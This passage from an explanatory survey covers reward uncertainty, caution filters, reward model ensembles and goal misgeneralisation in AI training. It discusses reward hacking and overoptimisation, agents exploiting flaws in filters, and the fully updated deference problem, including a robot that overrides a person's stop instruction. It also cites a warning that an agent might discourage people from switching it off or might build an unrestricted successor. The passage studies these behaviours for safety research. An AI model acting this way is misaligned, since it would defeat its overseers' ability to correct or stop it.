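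Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories about how much each arm paid. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. With a small α, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a filter that averaged all the theories' estimates. If each theory has the same prior and δ is 0.05, the theorem requires an α below 0.00005, so the guarantee applies only where the filter rejected almost every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce this excess caution.

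### Adjusting caution from experience

Designers who can tolerate occasional minor harm have another option, which is to let the agent adjust its own caution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give each action the score

usefulness − k × (deviation from a safe baseline action)

Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, rate every action. The deviation is the total difference between their ratings of the action and of the baseline. After each step, the program updates the weight k:

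new k = old k + step size × (observed harm − target rate)

Harm makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless step makes it slightly less so. If k rises high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. They prove that the average harm over t steps exceeds the target by at most

((k at which the agent always takes the baseline − starting k) / step size + 1) / t

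The excess is at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000 if k starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the baseline always wins at k = 1. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain rewards by behaving unethically. A language model played one of the games ten times, for 100 steps each time, while five smaller models acted as overseers.

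| Setting | Avoidable violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small advantage of the 15 per cent target over no oversight is only weak evidence of an improvement, but that target clearly did not reduce reward by much.

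Unlike the idealised agents, this method runs on existing language models. But it learns from harm that has already happened, and Overman and Bayati note that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. For example, a robot that destroys the whole garden once in 1,000 steps would meet a 1 per cent harm target.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The Bayesian guarantees require the true world to have a positive prior probability. If the prior excludes the true world, the agent can rule out every danger it knows about and still be wrong, with no warning. This can happen when the agent infers rewards using a mistaken model of how people answer. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the problem by including all computable worlds in the prior, which also makes their agent uncomputable. Plaut and colleagues don't need a prior over worlds, but the mentor's policy must belong to the class of policies the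 agent considers.

The theorems about unprecedented events hold even if the rewards don't reflect what people want. An agent with badly chosen rewards would still avoid causing an unprecedented catastrophe, as long as the other assumptions hold. This is an advantage over methods that are safe only if the true objective is in the consistent set. However, the theorems don't help with ordinary harm that has already occurred many times.

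All the mentor-based results also assume a safe mentor. The mentor must avoid dangerous actions when in control but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action, so its job is easier than monitoring the agent and stopping it in time. Even a careful mentor may not be safe enough over a long period, because small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task. A mentor may also take over in a situation that the agent has already made difficult. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still have to study whether mentors can stay safe when they take over from another policy.

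Computing the probabilities is the most immediate obstacle. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. The bound would then depend on the accuracy of those networks. An agent whose actions must pass the filter might also learn to exploit errors in it, as a chatbot can with its reward model.

### Fully updated deference

An agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to listen to people, because they know something it doesn't. Some researchers hoped this uncertainty would be enough to make the agent accept correction or let people switch it off. But its reason to listen disappears once it thinks it has learned all it can, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

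For example, suppose the garden robot believes that λ is either 2, which makes route B worth 3, or 5, which makes it worth −3. The robot is about to take B when the person tells it to wait. Waiting is worth 0, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the person would give this instruction 95 per cent of the time if λ is 5, and 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, if λ is 2. If the robot considers both values equally likely beforehand, the instruction raises the probability of λ = 5 to 95 per cent, and the robot waits. If previous answers have reduced the probability of λ = 5 to 0.1 per cent, the instruction raises it only to about 2 per cent. Route B still has an expected value of about 2.9, so the robot treats the instruction as a mistake and takes B.

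If λ really is 2, the robot is right to do so. But the person may have objected for a reason outside the hypothesis space, such as a bird's nest on the route. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI has reason to ask people about the colour, but not whether they want the paperclips.

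In the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter agrees that uncertainty about the objective matters only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find the problem very compelling. Defenders of this view argue that an agent that has correctly learned what people want should act on it, and that making it defer forever means making it ignore what it knows. Critics reply that people want to be able to correct the agent because it may have learned the wrong thing. This reply seems right to the extent that designers can't check the hypothesis space, because the agent's confidence is then poor evidence that it no longer needs correction.

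An agent may never become certain which objective is correct, because some ambiguity can remain even after unlimited feedback. But further questions would not reduce that ambiguity, so an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to ask them. A maximin agent would at least stay cautious about actions that are good under some of the remaining objectives and bad under others.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also hands over less and less often, but its safety doesn't depend on an incentive to learn. The twin world-models remain possible as long as the event hasn't happened, so the agent still avoids unprecedented actions after it has learned nearly everything else. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise hands over whenever a new situation lowers its predicted value enough. But neither theorem guarantees that a person can stop the agent in a familiar situation where it expects to do well.

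Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust than an off switch because the agent's own predictions trigger the handover. They warn that even an agent programmed to plan as if nobody will ever press its off switch might learn that it gets less reward after someone does, and try to persuade people not to press it or gain power over them. But an agent with their design might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. They leave preventing this to future work.

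## Do ensembles of neural reward models do the same job?

Nobody can list every reward model that fits a chatbot's training data, or compute the probabilities that the safety proofs require. Developers can instead train a few reward models, called a reward ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works well against some errors, but gives little protection against errors that all the models make.

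### How developers build an ensemble

A chatbot's reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a score, then fine-tune (adjust) the network to fit people's comparisons. To get several different reward models, they have to vary something in this process.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed takes the least compute of the ways to make ensemble members differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model on identical data. The seed changed only the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data. For each member, every comparison had an even chance of counting twice or not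 at all. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated the pretraining with five different seeds, which takes far more compute.

### Combining the scores

Suppose five members give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all give a second answer 1.5. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine such scores:

| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Preferred answer |
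|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 2.2 | 1.5 | first |
| Lowest score | −1 | 1.5 | second |
| Mean − λ × variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | second |

A large overestimate by one member can raise the mean, so the mean is not a cautious rule. Taking the lowest score is the maximin rule applied to five objectives. It avoids overestimating an answer as long as at least one member does not overestimate it. The third rule penalises disagreement, and developers set the strength of the penalty with λ.

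The lowest score and the variance across an ensemble are meaningful only if its members share a zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

### What five members can miss

An ensemble's members are a few outcomes of one training process. Suppose a tenth of the objectives in the consistent set give some action a terrible score. The maximin rule over the whole set would reject that action. But if five members are independent random draws from the set, the probability that none of them gives the terrible score is

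0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If 10 per cent of the objectives consistent with the feedback give an action a terrible score, an ensemble would need 29 independent members to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those objectives. If only 1 per cent do, it would need 299.

Correlated members do worse. Suppose that after 80 per cent of pretraining runs, no member ever gives the action a terrible score, and that after the other 20 per cent, each member has an even chance of doing so. Any single member still gives the terrible score 10 per cent of the time. But five members from the same pretraining run now all miss it with probability

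0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.81

These figures are for one action chosen in advance. A chatbot in training tries many answers and moves towards those with the highest scores, so it is likely to find answers that every member overrates. If 20 harmful answers each get a terrible score from a tenth of the consistent objectives, then on average about 12 of them will get no terrible score from any of five independent members.

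Training also doesn't draw at random from the consistent set. Members only need to fit the comparisons well on average, so they may contradict some answers, which the strict rule forbids. And each member starts from a network with particular biases, so training may never produce some objectives that fit the data.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

If disagreement between ensemble members reflected real uncertainty, we could use it to choose which questions to ask people. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one they estimated would be most informative, and looked up the human answer, until they had 4,096 answers. They then fine-tuned a model with 417 million parameters on these answers and measured how well it predicted other human choices.

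Picking comparisons at random worked at least as well as picking those on which the members disagreed most or those for which a model's prediction was closest to 50 per cent. Gleave and Irving suspect that the second method mostly found pairs of summaries that people could hardly tell apart, so the answers carried little information.

To find out why disagreement had failed, they trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared the ensemble's disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and only 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that choices it predicted with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. The ensemble therefore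 predicted fairly well how noisy people's answers would be, but its disagreement was a poor guide to where its predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving attribute the negative result to the pretrained model that the ensemble members share. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because each network stays close to where it started, but this also keeps the members close to each other. In a 2017 experiment, a similar method reduced the number of questions needed in about three quarters of the simulated control tasks and Atari games. The negative result comes from a single task, and writing new summaries for each question might have produced more informative comparisons than the dataset contained.

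### Protection against overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles for a different purpose, to stop a language model from exploiting its reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on these labels. In half of the experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

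They then optimised against the small models using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the sign of overoptimisation is that the gold model's score falls while the small models' score keeps rising.

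In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance penalty caused overoptimisation. Taking the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Final quality was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of them were wrong.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with the usual penalty for diverging from the original language model. With an ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality significantly. The benefit persisted when the researchers used larger reward models or changed the amount of data.

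These results show that ensembles help against noise. However, the experiment used false labels spread at random, which members are likely to overfit in different ways. Human mistakes tend to follow patterns, which every member can learn.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for shared mistakes. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for each combination of task and size.

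The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26 per cent if they did not. Residual ambiguity therefore affects real reward models, and an ordinary accuracy test misses most of it.

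The table shows how often the selected answer beat an answer from the language model before optimisation, according to a larger reward model. All figures are for the largest reward models in the comparison.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning runs, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining runs, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
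| Five pretraining runs, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning, as Gleave and Irving had predicted. The mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules, unlike in the results with noisy labels.

Reinforcement learning clearly overoptimised single reward models in many runs, ensembles that shared a pretraining run in fewer, and ensembles with separately pretrained members in the fewest. Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when the reward models were small. On summaries, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the true quality score from −0.34 to −0.82 with a separately pretrained ensemble and from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model. A second judge, a language model not trained on the comparison data, detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model did. The larger reward model was trained on the same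 comparisons, so it probably shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the optimised language models wrote. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training against the ensemble, the chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists. Summaries became twice as long and included much longer passages copied from the original post, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries or more copying. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of mistakes. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores could have prevented them.

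Reward models in an ensemble trained on the same comparisons tend to disagree about close calls, where a small change in the network reverses the prediction. Far from the data, they may all extrapolate the same trend. If slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the data, every member may give a very long summary a very high score. Optimisation pushes the language model away from close calls and towards such extremes, where agreement between members is least informative.

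### What each way of combining scores assumes

The disagreement over whether to use the mean or the lowest score is partly a disagreement about how wrong the members might be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution, which the members' scores approximate. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards the low scores, but pays a cost that grows with the size of the shift. The score that remains after the adversary's best move is

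−β × log( average over members of exp(−score / β) )

where β sets the cost. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst member and the result is the lowest score. The variance penalty is an approximation, with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution.

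For the answer with scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, the formula and the approximation give:

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below −1, which is lower than any member's score. A developer who raises λ to be safe may therefore reject an answer even though no member's score justifies rejecting it.

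Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the full formula. But small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. For normally distributed rewards, the typical relative error of the estimate with K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71 per cent for five members. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take 201 members.

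Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they did not train any models. Their formula makes it easier to choose a rule, but its result is always between the mean and the lowest score. If all five members rate a harmful answer highly, no value of β will correct the error.

### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection correlated members provide. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

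σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the errors of J judges have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the mean of their scores is as reliable as the mean of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are as reliable as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can't make the mean more reliable than that of two independent judges.

Disagreement between judges measures only the error they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. If every judge adds 2 points for a list, lists may really be worth 2 points more, or all the judges may be making the same mistake, and the scores would be identical. The same difficulty arises in telling an objective from its negation. More data of the same kind cannot resolve either case, so developers need outside evidence about quality.

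Many ensemble methods rely on the unstated assumption that the error in a reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's agents discounted rewards when an ensemble of value estimates or a group of simulated annotators disagreed, and this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simulated tasks. The assumption fails when the estimates or annotators share an error, because the measured uncertainty is then low while the reward is badly wrong.

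Searching among many answers makes any remaining error worse. If a program picks the best of K answers, and the errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v × log K)

where v is the variance of the mean score's error. With σ = 1 and K = 64, the limit is 2.9 for a single judge, 1.3 for five independent judges, and 2.2 for five judges with ρ = 0.5. If the program searches 4,096 answers instead, the limit for the five correlated judges rises to 3.2, which is more than a single judge allowed with 64.

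Afrin and Shihab then measured the errors of existing reward models. In one audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the audit measured quality with another learned judge. They prove that noise in such a measure cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

A second audit had a firmer standard because it used school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab tested every possible combination of five judges. On 120 test problems, five judges together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also inflated the score of the selected answer much less. The plain mean of the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, and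 no other rule for combining scores, including the lowest score and the variance penalty, was reliably different.

A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for about 37 per cent of the problems, so most of the possible gain was not achieved. Only 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, and stronger models may give different results. Afrin and Shihab also developed a statistical certificate for the size of the remaining error, but they had only 80 problems to calibrate it, and it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

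### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely and the rejected answers less likely. The change in an answer's probability then acts as its reward. DPO can also overoptimise, meaning that the quality of the answers may start to fall while the training measure is still improving.

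*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the lowest-score idea to this method. Its algorithm, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one version of the language model on each. To save memory, the versions share a base model, and each has its own small set of adjustable weights. The combined model gives each answer the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

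Suppose there are two versions and three possible answers. One version gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The combined model therefore favours the answer that both versions find acceptable over the favourite of either one. (The full algorithm first corrects for differences in the versions' zero points.)

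Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of user instructions. With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and then levelled off. The table compares PEPO at its best point with two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
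|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Two versions were enough for the smaller models and three for the Llama model. Adding more made some results worse, because each version then learned from less data.

Barla and colleagues also prove a guarantee for problems with a finite list of prompts and answers. The number of comparisons PEPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover the answers that policy would give. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy, including absurd ones. This is the kind of protection that Fluri and colleagues showed a single reward model lacks, but the proof requires

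7/2 × log(number of prompts × (number of answers)² / probability of failure)

versions. With 100 prompts, 10 possible answers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 43 versions. A language model can write vastly more than 10 answers to a prompt, and the experiments used two or three versions, so the guarantee doesn't explain the results. The experiments are good evidence that a small ensemble can stop a decline in quality. They do not show that it removes errors common to all the subsets, since every version starts from the same model and learns from the same kind of annotator.

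### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

Developers often combine the two approaches, first training a language model on stored comparisons and then continuing with a reward model that scores new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe, contrary to what one might expect.

Researchers used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model. The versions differed in a setting, also called β, that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The researchers then trained each version further against the mean score of three smaller reward models while tracking its accuracy on maths problems. They measured hacking damage by adding up the amounts by which growth in the reward score exceeded growth in accuracy. The damage was 31.1 for the version kept least close to its starting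 point, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the version kept closest.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a cautious first stage leaves the model with a narrow range of answers, and that the reward models disagree more about these answers and the second stage exploits them faster. The average disagreement did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the models' word choices, which should shrink under this explanation, was almost the same in all three versions. In the mathematical argument in the paper's appendix, variety also increases with β, which contradicts the claim the argument is meant to prove.

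The measure of damage has problems too. For most of the training, accuracy grew more than the reward score, which is the reverse of reward hacking, and the measure leaves out those periods. In the least cautious version, the gap reached about three million in that direction, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy that can be close to zero. The same β also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of cautious early training from that of cautious later training.

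This is weak evidence for the paradox because the experiment covered only three settings of one model. It is also not evidence against cautious ensembles, because "conservative" here means staying close to the starting model, and the second stage used the mean of the reward models, which ignores their disagreement. The experiment still gives developers a reason to test the second stage instead of assuming that a cautious first stage has made it safe.

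### What an ensemble costs and when it is worth it

The practical case for ensembles is strong. Each member is an ordinary network that standard gradient methods can train, and the combined score is a single number that fits into an existing training program. Developers don't need a solver, a list of features or a formula describing every objective consistent with the feedback. A small ensemble is also less likely to rule out every action than a very flexible set of consistent objectives, because training rarely produces the strange objectives that such a set contains.

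Researchers disagree about how much compute ensembles need. Coste and colleagues say they need relatively little, because developers can fine-tune several copies of an existing model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says they need too much to be practical for large language models that keep learning from new answers. Both can be right, because the five reward models in an ensemble are trained only once, but all five then have to score every answer the language model writes. The 2026 paper instead trains a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty about each answer.

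Sharing most of the network is another way to save computing time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on top of one network, so extra members add very little computation. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, this reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. But errors in the shared network will affect every member.

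The right ensemble design depends on which errors developers expect. Training a few members with different seeds takes little compute and removes much of the damage from noisy labels, but adding similar members does little about a mistake in the pretrained model or a bias among the annotators. Developers can pretrain members separately or train them to disagree, but neither helps with a bias in the comparisons. To find that bias, they need evidence from another source, such as a program that checks answers to maths problems.

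## Can these methods work at the size of modern neural networks?

Reward ensembles run on large language models because they keep only a handful of objectives. Methods that keep the whole consistent set have so far worked only on much smaller problems. If the garden robot tries ten values of λ, it has ten objectives to check. If it also tries ten values of μ, the weight on noise, it has 100. A grid with ten values for each of d weights has 10^d objectives, so the network architect's template, with six blanks, would need a million. The reward networks in Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting have more than 130,000 weights each, so their grid would have over 10^130,000 objectives. Representing the consistent set as a polytope avoids the grid, but only when value is a weighted sum of known features.

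### Where else the cost arises

The number of policies grows just as quickly. Computing exact minimax regret over a polytope of objectives requires a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 variables and about 10 million deterministic policies. A chatbot's state is the text so far, and a chatbot that chooses among 50,000 word fragments at each step can write about 10^470 different 100-fragment answers.

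Using regret also adds computation, because calculating it requires the best achievable value under each objective. That takes one line of arithmetic in the garden example, but for a language model it would take a separate training run per objective. Maximin avoids these extra runs because it uses only the chosen policy's score under each objective.

Lutz and colleagues proved in their August 2026 paper that minimax regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments, by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not z". In the planning problem, each variable is a state where the agent can choose "true" or "false". Each clause is a possible environment, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 as soon as one of its choices makes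 the clause true. A policy with zero regret in every environment is therefore a solution to the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

The environments in this proof differ in where actions lead but share the same objective. If the environment is known, the list of objectives is finite and the agent may randomise, a linear program with one constraint per objective finds the minimax regret policy. This is practical in a small environment. Computation becomes demanding when the objectives form a continuous set, which an adversary has to search, or when the environment is too large for a linear program.

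### How large a problem each method has solved

The algorithm of Lutz and colleagues repeatedly narrows a group of policies by fixing or forbidding one action in one state. It then calculates the best value the group could still achieve in each environment, and discards the group if even those values would mean more regret than the best policy found so far. On a laptop with a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal in nine of 13 test problems, while an older exact method managed three. One of the nine was a taxi problem with about 10^423 deterministic policies, which took 197 seconds. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A maintenance problem with 501 states took nine seconds, but a frozen lake problem with 64 squares was still unsolved after five minutes.

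Approximate methods also ran on these problems, but they sometimes returned much worse policies. On the taxi problem, the two approximations produced policies with worst-case regrets of 21.3 and 38.9, compared with the true minimum of 12.5.

For comparison, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, list open reward models with up to 70 billion parameters.

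| Method | Largest problem | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimax regret (Lutz and colleagues) | 501 states, 7 actions | 6 listed environments |
| Approximate minimax regret (same tests) | 501 states, 7 actions | 6 listed environments, without proof that the policy is best |
| Regret-driven questions (Regan and Boutilier) | 90 states, 10 actions | every objective within 900 intervals |
| Tail risk (Brown, Niekum and Petrik) | thousands of states | a sample of reward functions |
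| Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting | over 130,000 weights per objective | 16 sampled networks |
| Open reward model | 70 billion parameters | 1 objective |

The rows measure size in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, the largest reward model has about half a million times as many weights as a network in Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, and that method already keeps only 16 points from its set. Faster computers will not close such a gap, so researchers have instead changed what they keep.

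### Training members to disagree

Ordinary ensemble members resemble each other because nothing in their training pushes them to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a training method that does. It trains one network with several heads, which are small output layers that share the rest of the network. Each head must predict the training labels correctly. The heads must also give statistically independent answers on a second, unlabelled dataset from the setting where the system will be used.

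Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The unlabelled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass. If all four combinations are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree on half of the photographs, and one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Maximising disagreement would not produce this pair, because a head that contradicted the animal head on every unlabelled photograph would disagree more but still base its answer on the animal.

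The program then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. In the main image test, the labelled photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds over land. Each method had two members.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
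|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the members of an ordinary ensemble hardly helped, because none of them had learned the right rule. DivDis also worked on a tumour dataset with over a million images, reaching 90.4 per cent accuracy on images from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best alternative. Each training step takes only about twice the usual time and memory.

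However, the method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, which rewards heads for disagreeing on every unlabelled example. DivDis did best when the misleading feature matched the true label in half of the unlabelled data, and D-BAT did best when it matched in none of it. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Designers cannot measure this proportion in advance because the data have no labels. Using the second-best network architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

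Benoit and colleagues always chose the best hypothesis available, so these losses arose because the set contained no good hypothesis. They also found no meaningful improvement from using more than two hypotheses, although 20 simple linear heads had covered the possible rules well in a two-dimensional example in the original DivDis paper. DivDis therefore finds one important alternative with little computation, but it may miss others.

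### Two goals in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an agent's goal in a platform game where the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was at the far right in every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well, and a standard agent learned to go right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and kept jumping against the wall at the end.

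The ACE algorithm recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 new levels, without any rewards. By comparing these images with the training data, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person saw two images, one scoring highly under each candidate, and picked the right one, which provides one bit of information. The agent in this version then practised on the new levels with the chosen reward function.

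| Agent | Coin collected | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (random moves to the right) | 55.50% | |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE after one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Pursuing both goals raised the margin to 2.7 times the standard agent's, and one answer raised it to 4.5 times. Some of the second gain may come from extra practice that the standard agent did not have. But the ACE agent also turned back for coins it had passed, so its goal had clearly changed.

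The experiment is a neat, small example of keeping two objectives and asking about the difference. It does not test caution, because an agent can usually get the coin and then go right. If the two goals had conflicted, an agent that maximised their average would have ignored the conflict, like any agent that maximises expected value. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check how it finds candidate objectives or whether it would find a third.

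*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) approaches the same failure differently. It assumes that designers can train the agent in levels where the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the true goal. The paper leaves to future work the case where the true goal is ambiguous even in those levels, which is the case that keeping every objective consistent with the feedback is meant to handle.

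### A hundred heads on one reward model

HyRe, a 2024 method by Lee, Williams and colleagues, brought the DivDis approach to language models. Many heads share one reward model. Each head's output includes the output of a small random network that never changes, which keeps the heads from becoming identical, though nothing forces them to disagree. A hundred heads add 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion, or 0.03 per cent.

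When a few labelled comparisons arrive from a new user or topic, the program sets each head's weight in proportion to

exp(−number of comparisons the head gets wrong)

A head with no mistakes then has about 7.4 times the weight of a head with two. Lowering a head's weight gradually, instead of cutting the head, protects against false answers. Scoring heads by the probability they gave each answer worked less well, because one wrong label could almost eliminate a good head.

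The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. The number of answers is per dataset in the collection.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

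With ten answers, the 8-billion-parameter model almost matched a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 95.1 per cent. The gains from fewer answers were small, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed five just to recover its original accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy when the weights are chosen using the test answers, so no real system could reach it. But it shows that the heads already contained much better objectives than ten answers could identify.

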